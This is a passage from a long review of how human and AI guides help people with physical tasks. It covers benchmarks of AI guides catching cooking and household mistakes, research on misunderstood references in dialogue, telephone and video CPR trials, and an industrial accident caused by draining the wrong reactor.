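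Even with this help, the models scored well below the human instructors' 0.921. Telling Gemini when to speak closed about 23% of the gap, and giving it the type of reason and the facts closed another 11%, which left about two-thirds. For JoyAI-VL-Interaction, more than four-fifths of the gap remained. Some of what remains may be good advice that differed from the instructor's, which the test counts as wrong. The rest suggests that these models often can't work out what to tell the user even when they are given the facts, which a better camera or sharper object recognition would not fix.

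### Catching mistakes in the kitchen

Cooking is a popular test because people make many kinds of mistakes, few of them dangerous. In *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?*, Bhattacharyya, Xu and colleagues (2025) took existing cooking videos, some with mistakes, and added instructions and warnings timed to when each mistake becomes visible. As the video plays, an AI guide must give the next instruction, recognise when the cook has carried it out, and warn about errors.

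In *Streaming Interventions*, Bhattacharyya, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used corrections that experts had given in real kitchens. Four of the 12 models they tested without special training caught no mistakes. The table shows some of the others.

| Model and test | Warnings that were right | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, one recipe step at a time | 18% | 18% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, whole recipes | 5% | 20% |
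| LiveCC, one recipe step at a time | 3% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-2B with special training, one recipe step at a time | 39% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-2B with special training, whole recipes | 30% | 8% |

Gemini-3-Flash caught about as many mistakes in whole recipes as in single steps, but gave many more false warnings. In a whole recipe, the guide has to keep track of which step the cook is on, and if it loses track, it will treat correct actions as errors. The special training used ordinary cooking videos that the researchers turned into examples of mistakes and corrections. It made a very small model more cautious and more often right, but the model still missed most mistakes. Much stronger models than these were publicly available by December 2026.

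Programs built only to detect errors have similar trouble. Li and colleagues list a 2025 method that caught 59% of the mistakes in HoloAssist, but only 14% of its alarms were correct. A guide should accept more false alarms at a breaker board than in a kitchen, but if most of its warnings are false, the follower may ignore a correct one.

### Wrong object or wrong step

A follower can do the right step to the wrong object, such as switching off the upper breaker, or do the wrong step to the right object, such as unscrewing the socket before the power is off. These mistakes need different corrections. Most scores for AI guides combine the two kinds of mistake, although the labels would sometimes make it possible to separate them. Zhao and colleagues labelled whether each instructor's correction concerned an object or tool, a method, a quantity, the order of steps or a result, but they grouped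 their main results by what triggered the remark.

Kundu and colleagues come closest to testing step mistakes and object mistakes separately. Volunteers wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses filmed 700 short household tasks, and some followed scripts that told them to skip a step, do the steps in the wrong order, or use a wrong tool, ingredient or technique. Skipping or reordering steps is a mistake about the step, and using a wrong tool or ingredient is a mistake about the object. But the published detection rates combine all of these mistakes. They measure how often each model spoke up when the user departed from the plan, depending on what plan the model had.

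| Model | No plan | Plan written by a model | Correct plan from the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 46% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 11% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, trained as watcher and planner | Not tested | 79% | 99.6% |

Without a plan, GPT-5.2 interrupted almost all the time, so its 99% is not evidence of skill. More surprisingly, the three untrained models detected fewer departures when they had a plan. Kundu and colleagues suggest that when a plan keeps repeating the current step, a model is more likely to treat that step as still under way.

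The trained system did much better, but two examples in the paper are a reason to treat the scores with caution. In one, a user adjusting a skateboard is scripted to pick up the wrong tool. The reference answer for that moment is the scripted mistake itself, "Grab a regular household wrench instead of a skate tool", and the trained system matched it by telling the user to pick up a household wrench. A little later, GPT-5.2 correctly told the user not to use that wrench, but this counted as an error because the guide was supposed to be silent at that point. A session about inflating a basketball has the same fault. The paper doesn't show how common this is, but the near-perfect scores in the last column came from plans that included the scripted mistakes and their fixes, which no real guide would have in advance.

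In other examples, the models failed to correct a user who had picked up the wrong tool. A user tightening a tap handle picked up a screwdriver that didn't fit the screw. Claude Opus 4.6 said "Good", said the user had put the screwdriver down, and went on to the next step. The user was on the right step but had the wrong tool, so the reply would have confirmed the mistake. In the basketball example, Gemini 3.1 Pro said nothing when the user picked up a bicycle pump whose needle didn't fit the valve.

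Sometimes the two kinds of mistake can't be separated. In a session about taking apart a nightstand, the plan has one step for each of four identical legs, so a guide that loses count is wrong about both the object and the step. It can avoid this by asking the follower to set each leg aside once it is off, or to mark the ones that are done, so that it can see which legs are finished instead of having to remember. Similarly, a piece of tape on the lower kitchen switch would let both the guide and the follower recognize that switch for the rest of the job.

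### Trials with live users

Only a trial with live users shows what happens when a follower acts on an AI guide's words. Zhao and colleagues consider such trials the real test but too expensive to run on a large scale. *Pro²Assist*, a 2026 system from Columbia ICSL, tracks the wearer's current step and offers help without being asked. Twenty people took part in a user study of the system, and its developers report that it supported people through real tasks. *Towards Effective Human in the Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) describes an augmented-reality guide for tasks from cooking to battlefield medicine, and found that people completed more of a task with its help.

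These results are consistent with low scores for unprompted corrections. A guide that misses most mistakes can still help a great deal by giving the next instruction and answering questions, because people notice many of their own mistakes. Completion rates are also a poor measure of wrong identifications. Someone who switches off the wrong breaker and then replaces the socket while it is live has still completed the task. A trial could measure wrong identifications directly by placing a lookalike beside each important object and recording how often people touch it, how often the guide speaks up, and whether it does so before they act.

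The guide and the follower can also disagree during live use. *ProcAgent* gives the user the final say if the camera image doesn't fit the plan. This is sensible when the camera is more likely to be wrong than the person, for example when a hand hides the label. But a follower who has the wrong switch will be just as sure as one who has the right switch, so the guide should still ask which row the switch is in before accepting the follower's judgment.

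## Noticing and repairing a wrong identification

In one phone call from Cohen's pump study, the follower fits two parts in the wrong place and neither person notices. Bradley Goodman's *Reference Identification and Reference Identification Failures* (1986) prints the call with notes on what the follower did at each line.

The guide asks for a blue cap with two little teeth, and then for a pink piece whose "little hole" goes over them, though the pink piece has two holes. The follower starts to fit it, stops, looks again and fits it correctly, without mentioning that the description was wrong. The follower then screws the cap onto the bottom of the main tube. When the guide asks for "a red plastic piece", the follower reaches for a nozzle, but switches to the right part, a valve, after hearing that it has "four gizmos".

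The trouble starts when the guide describes where the valve goes as "the open part of the main tube, the lower valve", meaning an opening in the side of the tube. The follower instead puts the valve into a hole in the blue cap and says, "All right." The guide adds that it "just fits loosely", then tells the follower to put a clear elbow joint over "the bottom opening, too". The follower tries the joint on the blue cap and says, "Okay." As the guide begins the next step, the follower asks which end of the joint to use. The guide says the big end, and the follower twists the joint to force it onto the cap.

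The valve went easily into the wrong hole. A loose fit might have worried the follower, but the guide had just said to expect one. "The bottom opening" described the hole in the cap at least as well as the one in the side, so the next instruction seemed to confirm that the follower had the right hole. The follower meant "okay" each time. Goodman observes that completing an action tends to make listeners more confident that they have understood. The guide's only clue was the follower's question about the ends, which came after the follower had already said "okay" to that step. The guide answered it without asking which opening the follower was looking at.

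In another call, the follower did ask about the right detail. The guide again meant the lower side opening and called it "a bottom hole", but the follower had turned the tube over and was looking at the hole in its base. The follower asked, "On the very bottom?" and the guide replied, "On the bottom, yes," leaving out "very", the word that distinguished the two openings. A new detail, such as "in the side, near the bottom", would have exposed the mistake.

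### How often people miss it

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, measured silent misidentification in 128 recorded conversations from the Map Task, an exercise in which a guide describes a route for a follower to draw. The two have slightly different maps and can't see each other's. For 13,077 referring expressions, the researchers compared the landmark the speaker meant with the one the listener settled on.

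The two people had different landmarks in mind for only 1.8% of the expressions. The rate was 0.2% for landmarks that were identical on both maps, but 12% for those that appeared twice on the guide's map and once on the follower's. These duplicates accounted for almost half of the misunderstandings. At the breaker board, the follower rather than the guide can see the duplicate, so the rate there could be different. GPT-5 labelled the expressions, and a person who checked 504 of them found at least one error in 5.6%, so the small percentages are approximate.

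### Why descriptions fail

Goodman sorted the pump misunderstandings about objects into four kinds.

| Kind of failure | In the pump calls and sessions | At the breaker board |
|---|---|---|
| Too little or too much detail | "The hole at the green end" fitted three holes. In another case, the follower had found the right piece but took a different one as the guide kept adding details | "The kitchen switch" fits two switches |
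| Attention on different objects | The guide went back to an earlier part without saying so, and the follower began removing the latest one | The guide says "switch it off" about the breaker while the follower is looking at the switch on the socket |
| Different ideas of the task | One person could be talking about taking the pump apart and the other about replacing it | "The new one" means a socket to the guide and a breaker to the follower |
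| A poor comparison | "The big blue stopper" made the follower pick up a large chamber instead of a cap | "The one like a light switch" fits all eight |

A description can also contain a mistake, and people often find the right object anyway. If someone asks for "the blue block" and the only likely candidate is turquoise, most listeners will pick it up. Earlier computer programs couldn't do this, because they searched for an object that matched every part of the description and failed if there wasn't one. Goodman designed a program called FWIM, for "Find What I Mean", that relaxes a faulty description until an object fits.

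The program first collects objects that nearly match. It then ranks the features by which to relax first, and tries replacing a value with a similar one, such as turquoise with blue, before ignoring the feature. If several candidates are left, it tries the requested action on each. In Goodman's example, the speaker mentions a rounded piece with a turquoise base, but none of the parts is turquoise. The program rules out a violet tube, because violet is too far from turquoise, and keeps two parts with blue bases. To choose between them, it asks the user which one "fits loosely". This test is risky because the valve in the phone call also fitted loosely in the wrong hole.

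Goodman used the recordings to draw up rules for the order in which to relax parts of a description. One rule is to relax adjectives first, then phrases such as "with a blue base", and finally clauses such as "that has two outlets", because speakers seem to take more care over clauses. Another is to relax colour and shape before relative size and position, which speakers have to judge by comparing objects. For example, followers who heard "the large blue tube" tended to choose the largest tube, which was violet, over a smaller blue one. Goodman tested the program with only a small set of rules and simulated parts of the program, so the rules describe what these followers did and may not suit other tasks.

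Suppose a guide with an inaccurate drawing of the breaker board asks for "the grey switch in the lower row that's marked 'kitchen sockets'". All eight switches are black, and the two relevant labels say only "kitchen". Goodman's rule about wording relaxes the row requirement before the label requirement. The rule about perception suggests keeping the row requirement longer, because reading a label takes less judgement than comparing positions. The table shows which switches fit the description under each order.

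| Stage | Label relaxed before row | Row relaxed before label |
|---|---|---|
| The description as given | None | None |
| Ignore "grey" | None | None |
| Next change | Shorten the label to "kitchen": only the lower kitchen switch fits | Ignore the row: none |
| Last change | Not needed | Shorten the label to "kitchen": both kitchen switches fit |

When the rules disagree, Goodman's program scores each candidate under every rule and adds up the scores, favouring candidates that need fewer changes. The lower kitchen switch needs two changes and the upper one needs three, so the program would probably choose the lower one.

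Relaxing a description works if the intended object is in view and the guide has made a small mistake, but it fails if the guide is right and the follower is looking in the wrong place. Suppose the half-open cover of the board hides the lower row of switches, and the guide asks for "the lower switch marked kitchen". The follower sees four switches, one marked "kitchen". If the follower ignores "lower", the description fits that switch, and the follower says "okay". "Lower" was the only word that could have shown the follower that something was wrong, and the guide doesn't know that the follower ignored it.

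Followers do this partly because it usually works, as it did with the pink piece and its two holes. A guide can make it less likely by saying at the start, "If anything I say doesn't match what you see, tell me, even if you think you know what I mean."

### Repairing a description together

The program that Heeman and Hirst describe in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions* points out faulty descriptions instead of silently relaxing them. It rejects a description that fits no object and identifies the part it couldn't match. If several objects fit, it postpones judgement and suggests a detail to add.

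In their example, a person says, "See the weird creature." The program has two weird objects on its list, a fern in the corner and an aerial on the television. It chooses one arbitrarily and asks, "In the corner?" The person replies, "No, on the television," and the program says, "Okay." The wrong guess did no harm because the person heard it and could correct it.

In this model, each party also has to accept the other's report that a description has failed. If the follower says that none of the switches is grey, the guide must stop using "grey", even if the drawing shows a grey switch.

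With the lower row hidden, a follower who behaved like this program would ask, "What lower switch?", and the guide could tell them to open the cover fully. But the program starts a repair only when one party detects a problem. If the guide had asked for "the switch marked kitchen", exactly one visible switch would fit, and the program would accept it, as a person would, even if the guide meant one in the hidden row. The guide has to look for other signs to catch this kind of mistake.

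### Signs of trouble and ways to respond

Goodman considers a mismatch between the instructions and the scene the strongest sign of a wrong identification. The follower may find nothing that fits the description, be unable to carry out the action, or carry it out without getting the expected result. The action may also undo an earlier step. The cause may be an unnoticed mistake made several steps earlier.

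| Sign | Example | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | "Er... okay, I think so" | The follower has ignored part of the description | Ask what the follower sees |
| An unexpected question | "Do I have to unscrew something to reach it?" | The follower is looking at a different object | Find out which object the question is about before answering |
| A missing result | A kettle plugged into the kitchen socket still lights up | The follower switched off the wrong breaker | Go back to the last object that both confirmed |
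| A part left over | A plate screw is still on the table | An earlier part went in the wrong place | Go back to the step that used that part |

Hesitation is the weakest of these signs. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, studied 5,191 typed conversations in which two people with different views had to agree on one dot in a picture. The failed conversations contained more hedging than the successful ones, but the amount of hedging or questioning did not usefully predict success. They argue that it mattered more whether a question cleared up the particular ambiguity. An AI guide may also miss the hesitation. *Mm, Wat?* (2025) notes that conversational agents struggle to recognise when users are having trouble with something the agent said.

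An AI guide may also get fewer warnings than a human guide. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. It also cites a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which participants started repairs less often over a text interface, and even less often if they knew a machine had written the words. A long stretch without questions is therefore weaker evidence of understanding for an AI guide than for a human one.

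If the guide doesn't know where the misunderstanding began, the best response is an open question, such as "Tell me what's on either side of the switch you're touching." Once the guide knows which object the follower has, it should describe the right one by a different feature. Repeating the same words usually leads the follower back to the same wrong object, as it did for the helpdesk agent who kept calling F3 the lowest button.

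Repairing a wrong identification means going back to the last object that both people confirmed with more than an "okay". In the pump call, the guide should have gone back past the elbow joint and the valve to the main tube, and asked the follower to describe its openings. Correcting only the elbow joint would have left the valve in the wrong hole.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes what the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff called third-position repair, in which one person says something, the other's response reveals a misunderstanding, and the first person corrects it in the next turn. This is often the last chance to fix the problem easily, before later steps depend on it. A guide who hears a mistaken "Got it, top row" should therefore say "No, the row below" at once, and wait until the follower has moved before giving the next instruction.

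A repair may also need repeating later. In one Map Task conversation, the guide's map had two places called "vast meadow" and the follower's had only the upper one. The guide meant the lower meadow, but the follower thought of the upper one. When the follower mentioned the landmarks just above the upper meadow, the guide accepted that description, and both then meant that meadow. Later the guide said "a vast meadow" again, meaning the lower one, and the follower couldn't find it.

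Zhu and colleagues found that understanding broke down again after initial agreement for 39% of the duplicated landmarks, compared with 10% of the identical ones. The repairs had usually worked, but mentioning the landmark again brought back the ambiguity. After sorting out the two kitchen switches, the guide should therefore keep "bottom" in the switch's name for the rest of the job.

### How AI models handle corrections

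An AI guide may also pick the wrong object, for example if it outlines the upper switch and the follower says, "No, the one below." In *Repairs in a Block World*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) tested how well vision-language models use such corrections. They collected 795 short dialogues in which people told a simulated robot which of ten similar blocks to move. The robot sometimes pointed to the wrong one, and the person corrected it. The researchers then gave the dialogues to models and to 22 people and asked both to choose the block.

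| Who chose the block | Right after the first instruction | Right after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5, trained on the task | 16% | 60% |
| Idefics2, trained on the task | 21% | 43% |

Corrections helped all the models, but none became as accurate as people. Even on the dialogues where both people who tried chose the right block, GPT-4o was right only 45% of the time. The models handled "left" and "above" fairly well but had trouble with rows and columns, terms a guide needs at a breaker board. Idefics2 also tended to overcorrect, so after being told "right" it could move its choice to the far right of the picture.

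The researchers suspected that the models were learning bad habits from the robot's wrong answers in the training dialogues. When they stopped training the models to reproduce those answers, the results were mixed. Training them to produce only the final answer worked better, raising LLaVA's accuracy after a correction from 44% to 54% and Idefics2's from 26% to 47% in the main test. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones were public by December 2026.

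A guide has to judge whether a correction is right before accepting it. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested five language models in four-turn conversations in which users challenged the models' answers to questions. Some models almost completely resisted corrections, even appropriate ones, while others easily accepted wrong ones. Either fault is dangerous at the breaker board, because the guide will either keep insisting on the upper switch or agree with a follower who has the wrong one. Models also seldom correct themselves without prompting, as Wang and Rambow found in their picture-matching game.

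Two tests from September 2026 measure related skills. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) has a user ask a series of questions about a picture while unknowingly misdescribing a detail of an object, such as its position. The model can see the picture but isn't told about the mistake, and the test records whether its answers correct it. A model that doesn't correct such mistakes would let a follower go on talking about the wrong switch. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) tests whether a robot's decision changes when a new instruction calls for a different action, and stays the same when it doesn't. An AI guide likewise needs to treat "the bottom one" and "the lower one" as the same switch, and "the top one" as a different switch.

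Zhu and colleagues tested whether models can detect a misunderstanding between two people. They gave GPT-5, Qwen3.6-35B and Llama-4-Scout 200 expressions from the Map Task, half of them problematic. Shown only the guide's map and asked whether the expression was ambiguous on it, each model was right on at least 92% of the problem cases. Shown both maps and asked whether the two people meant the same landmark, no model was right on more than 43% of them. GPT-5 recognised only 35% of the actual misunderstandings.

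The researchers conclude that seeing both maps made the problem harder to detect. But they also changed the question, and counting landmarks with the same name is easier than working out what two people have in mind. In a further experiment, which is more useful for designing a guide, a model interpreted the expression on each map separately, and the researchers counted any difference as a warning. This way, GPT-5 and the smaller Gemma-4-31B both flagged all 13 misunderstandings that the people later repaired. When the models were given both maps together, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Gemma flagged 5. These scores ignore false alarms, so a system that flagged every expression would also have caught all 13.

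An AI guide could do something similar before it speaks by checking its description against both its own drawing of the board and a list of what the follower has reported. If the drawing has one switch marked "kitchen" and the follower's list has two, the guide needs to say which row it means.

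## How a wrong identification leads to injury or damage

Most wrong identifications do no harm. For example, a follower who picks up the wrong screw finds that it doesn't fit and puts it back. Harm usually occurs only when a description fits more than one object, the follower chooses the wrong one, nothing reveals the mistake, and the follower then does something that can't be undone.

Suppose the guide says, "Switch off the one marked kitchen," and the follower switches off the upper breaker, which feeds the fridge but not the socket they are about to open. The fridge stops humming, so the follower reports that the power is off. The socket has no indicator light, live copper looks the same as dead copper, and the follower can remove the plastic faceplate without getting a shock. They may not discover the mistake until they touch a terminal and are shocked.

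In this case, the harm came several minutes after the mistake. Flipping the wrong breaker hurt nobody at the time, and the follower could have reversed it in a second. Every later step went as expected, which made the mistake harder to suspect. If the job had been to cut one of two grey cables, the wrong choice would have caused damage immediately, with no time to notice the mistake.

Harm occurs only if every link in the chain occurs, so its probability is the product of the links' probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the description fits two switches in 10% of jobs, the follower then picks the wrong one 50% of the time, nothing reveals the mistake in 80% of those cases, and the follower then touches a live part 50% of the time. The chance of a shock is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2% of jobs. Halving any one of these numbers halves the risk. But four out of five jobs with an ambiguous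 description end without a shock, so a guide that learns only from accidents will usually get no warning that its descriptions are poor.

### How small error rates add up

Replacing a socket can easily involve a dozen references to objects. If each has a 98% chance of being understood correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%.

| Chance that each reference is right | At least one error in 12 references | At least one error in 30 references |
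|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 11.4% | 26.0% |
| 98% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
| 95% | 46.0% | 78.5% |

To keep the chance of any error in twelve references below 1%, the guide and follower would have to misunderstand each other less than about once in 1,200 references.

The 98% figure is realistic for people, since it is close to the rate of agreement in the Map Task conversations. Assuming that errors are independent is less realistic, because one misunderstanding often leads to another. The share of jobs with an error must lie between 2% and 24%. It would be 2% if every job had either twelve errors or none, and 24% if no job had more than one.

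Errors are also more likely for some references than for others. If a job has eleven references with the Map Task's error rate for identical landmarks (0.2%) and one with its rate for duplicated landmarks (12%), the chance of at least one error is 13.9%. Lowering that one reference's error rate to 0.2% reduces the chance to 2.4%. At the breaker board, most of the risk comes from the two kitchen switches, so extra care with the plate screws would barely change the total.

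### Where callers put their hands

Emergency calls provide the best evidence on how misunderstanding a remote guide can cause harm. Dispatchers often talk callers through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which involves pressing repeatedly on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped. The hands should go on the lower half of the breastbone, but callers sometimes put them on the abdomen. Even if this causes no injury, the patient loses minutes of effective treatment.

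*New pre-arrival instructions can avoid abdominal hand placement for chest compressions* (Birkenes, Myklebust and Kramer-Johansen, 2013) compared two ways of telling someone by telephone where to place their hands. The patient was a man lying on the floor in three layers of clothes. One group of volunteers heard the standard instruction to kneel beside the chest and place their hands in its center. The other group first had to lay the patient's nearer arm straight out and kneel with one knee on each side of it, then place their hands midway between the nipples.

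| Where the hands went | "Center of the chest" (18 people) | Arm and nipples as landmarks (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| On or above the line between the nipples | 2 | 11 |
| Below that line, but on the chest | 11 | 7 |
| On the abdomen | 5 | 0 |

In an earlier simulation, the researchers had seen people take "the center of the chest" to mean the center of the torso. Many had also knelt too far down the body, which brought the abdomen within easier reach. The new wording specified the caller's position before it mentioned the hands. Another volunteer, who heard the standard wording, put the patient's hands on the center of his chest instead of her own.

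The trial was small, and if four people instead of five had pressed on the abdomen, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers changed two instructions at once, so they couldn't tell which one helped. Two of the researchers worked for Laerdal Medical, which sponsored the study.

They also didn't time the instructions, although they expected the longer version to delay the first compression. They cite an estimate that survival falls by 2.3 percentage points for each minute's delay, and studies in which patients who received competent CPR were more than three times as likely to survive. If survival is 12% with the hands in the right place and 4% with them on the abdomen, and 5 callers in 18 press on the abdomen, average survival is 9.8%. By this rough calculation, wording that prevented all of these errors would be worth a delay of up to about 58 seconds.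 This probably overstates the benefit, because competent CPR involves more than hand position.

Other trials of wording had mixed results. *BLS 2113 DA-CPR instruction* (2024), a table of studies from the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), includes a 2017 trial in which a new protocol raised the share of people with correct hand position from 36% to 61%. In another trial, telling callers to remove the patient's clothes delayed the first compression from 79 to 109 seconds without improving the compressions. *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions* (Hölzing, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2023) tested new wording for the breathing check in a German protocol. Hand position was correct in about nine cases out of ten with either version, which is unsurprising because the new wording did not concern hand position.

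*Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2019 review, found that new telephone instructions improved CPR or got it started sooner in seven of ten studies. But the changes varied widely, from using a speakerphone to asking callers to push as hard as they could. *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science* (Bray, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) strongly recommends that dispatchers give CPR instructions, but makes no statement on how to improve them because the evidence is too weak.

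### What a camera adds to an emergency call

A dispatcher who can see the caller's hands doesn't have to rely on the first description being right. Szöllősi, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized controlled simulation trial*, asked 147 Hungarian students to perform CPR on a manikin for two minutes. A dispatcher guided some by video and others by telephone, and the rest had no guidance.

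| | Video | Telephone | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hand position at the start | 52% | 57% | 71% |
| Correct hand position at the end | 96% | 57% | 71% |
| Average time to first compression | 77.5 seconds | 86.1 seconds | 31.3 seconds |

The differences at the start could be due to chance. The video dispatchers then corrected mistakes as they saw them, and nearly all their students finished with their hands in the right place. Of the 49 students guided by telephone, 28 had the correct hand position at the start and 28 at the end. The telephone dispatchers counted aloud for ten seconds in every thirty to help with the rhythm, but could not tell that many students were pressing in the wrong place.

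Both kinds of guidance delayed the first compression by about 45 seconds or more. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the dispatchers because 88% of the students had received first aid training, and the researchers had told all of them to give first aid. A frightened, untrained caller might not start compressions at all without a dispatcher. Even with video, only 10% of the students achieved the right hand position, depth and rate together.

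Video may help untrained people most. In a 2022 trial of CPR on a child manikin, listed in ILCOR's table, video raised the share of untrained volunteers with adequate hand position from 23% to 60%, but the share of trained volunteers only from 77% to 80%, compared with telephone instruction. *Outcomes of audio-instructed and video-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Bielski, Böttiger and colleagues, 2022) combined five earlier simulation trials and found adequate hand position in 78% of people with video and 67% with voice alone. Results varied so much between the trials that this difference could be due to chance.

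CPR can start later or sooner with a video call than with a voice call. In a 2009 trial in ILCOR's table, the first compression came after 145 seconds with video and 116 with voice, but in a 2011 trial it came after 184 seconds with video and 211 with voice. Much depends on how long it takes to connect the call and aim the camera. Dispatchers in Seoul avoid some of the delay by giving the first round of instructions by voice and then asking another person at the scene to start a video call. A caller who is alone may not be able to do this.

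Real emergencies are harder than simulations. ILCOR's table also includes a 2021 study of real calls, in which hand position was correct in 55.6% of cases before video guidance and 72.2% afterwards. More than a quarter of the callers still had their hands in the wrong place after a dispatcher watched and advised them.

Sometimes the dispatcher can't see the mistake. In *Are smart glasses feasible for dispatch prehospital assistance during on-boat cardiac arrest?* (Barcala-Furelos, Aranda-García and colleagues, 2023), 12 fishermen wearing smart glasses with a camera treated a manikin on a moving boat. The dispatcher judged that all 12 had their hands in the right place, but an instructor on the boat judged that a third did not. The view from above showed the chest sinking but not which part of the hand was touching it, and the hands often left the picture when the fisherman leaned forward.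 Compressions became deeper with the dispatcher's help, but hand position hardly changed.

Better filming can reduce this problem. *Video livestreaming from medical emergency callers' smartphones to emergency medical dispatch centres*, a 2024 review, describes an Israeli simulation that tested rules for filming during the call. With the rules, people kept their hands in the correct position for more of the time than people guided by telephone, but compression depth and rate did not improve.

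### Whether video saves lives

The evidence that video guidance improves survival comes mainly from Seoul. *The effect of video-instructed versus audio-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Lee, You and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 2,109 adults who had a cardiac arrest in front of a witness in 2018 or 2019. When helpers received video guidance, 27.1% of patients survived to leave hospital, compared with 12.3% when helpers received only voice guidance.

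These patients were not randomly assigned to video or voice, and the two groups differed from the start. The video patients were about seven years younger on average and less likely to be at home. When paramedics arrived, 39.5% of them had a heart rhythm that a defibrillator could treat, compared with 20.8% of the voice patients. People with such rhythms are much more likely to survive. Video also usually needed a second person at the scene, who could take over when the first got tired.

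After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, illnesses and location, the odds of survival were still 1.81 times as high with video. They hadn't adjusted for heart rhythm, so they also analysed the patients by rhythm. Video was clearly associated with better survival among patients with treatable rhythms, but the result for the others was uncertain. An earlier study of Seoul patients from 2017 found that 14.3% survived with video and 8.9% with voice, but after adjustment that difference could have been due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that dispatchers were still learning to use video in 2017.

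In both of these studies, the video patients had better chances of survival to begin with. Bielski and colleagues combined the studies and concluded that video guidance significantly increased survival, but combining them doesn't remove the weakness they share. Hussain and Soldera (2025) also call the evidence compelling in *Telemedicine in cardiac arrest protocols*. *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness* describes the evidence as insufficient to recommend widespread use, which is the better reading given this weakness.

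Even if video saves lives, correcting hand position may not be the main reason. Lee and colleagues couldn't record how each helper's technique changed during a real emergency. Video also lets a dispatcher see whether the patient is breathing, speed up the compressions and tell a tired helper to swap with someone else.

### Draining the wrong reactor

The following two industrial accidents show how picking the wrong one of several similar objects can lead to injury or damage. Neither involved a remote guide, so they are only analogies.

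On April 23, 2004, an explosion at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five people and injured three, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007). The factory made PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, in 24 reactors. An operator had washed out one of the reactors and went downstairs to drain it. He is believed to have turned towards the wrong cluster of reactors, according to the University of Michigan's teaching summary, *Formosa Plastics Vinyl Chloride Release* (2021). He reached a reactor that was still making PVC and tried to open its valves.

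The bottom valve would not open because a safety interlock kept it shut while the reactor was under pressure. The operator could have realized from this that he was at the wrong reactor. But if he believed he was at the clean, empty one, a stuck valve would have looked like an equipment fault. He bypassed the interlock, and the hot contents poured onto the floor and exploded.

Several features of the building made the mistake easy to make and hard to notice. EHS Today's *CSB*, a news report on the investigation, mentions that the reactors stood in similar groups of four. The lower level had no gauges or lights to show what each reactor was doing. Operators there had no radio or intercom to reach the people at the control panels upstairs.

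A radio alone might not have been enough. If the operator had asked for permission to drain the reactor he thought he was at, a colleague upstairs could have checked that reactor, found it clean and said yes. The two would have agreed on the reactor's name while the operator stood in front of a different one. A guide who tells a follower to go ahead with "the kitchen switch" can make the same mistake.

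The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report and Safety Video on Formosa Plastics Explosion* describes an earlier warning to the company. In 2003, an operator at another Formosa factory, in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, opened the bottom valve on the wrong reactor and released 8,000 pounds (about 3,600 kilograms) of vinyl chloride into the air. The company made some improvements in Baton Rouge but decided that Illiopolis didn't need them because its valve controls were different. In February 2004, two months before the explosion, an Illiopolis operator bypassed an interlock and released a significant amount of the chemical.

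In a 1999 analysis, the factory's previous owner, Borden, had also identified the possibility of a massive release but concluded that the interlock was enough to prevent it. The interlock did detect the pressure in April 2004, but it had no way to show the operator why the valve was shut.

### What tests of AI guides have recorded

An AI guide can cause harm when it gives the wrong instruction or when the person applies a correct instruction to the wrong object. For example, the guide might name the wrong medicine for a heart attack patient, or it might name the right one but the person picks up a similar bottle. More medical knowledge would help the guide prevent only the first error. Most tests of AI on first aid measure only the quality of the advice.

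*Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* reports a February 2023 test in which researchers asked Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana eight spoken questions each about CPR. Only 4 of the 32 responses gave spoken instructions, and another 7 gave instructions only as text, which is difficult to read while pressing on someone's chest. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, answered the same questions in writing and gave CPR instructions for six of the eight. Across all five systems, 17 responses gave instructions, and 71% of those described where to put the hands, while the other five or so left the caller to work that out.

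*Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a 2026 review, describes two tests of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In one, the chatbot answered questions about first aid for a heart attack, and its answers contained incorrect advice in 25% of cases for users in the Gambia and the United States, and 45% for users in India. In the other, it acted as an emergency dispatcher. When the caller was unsure whether the victim was breathing, it failed to ask for the address in five out of ten attempts. None of these serious faults involved identifying the wrong object. The systems are also several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about the assistants available in December 2026.

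These tests scored answers, but no one carried out the instructions on a patient. They therefore document no injuries from identifying the wrong object and can't show whether such injuries have happened in ordinary use.

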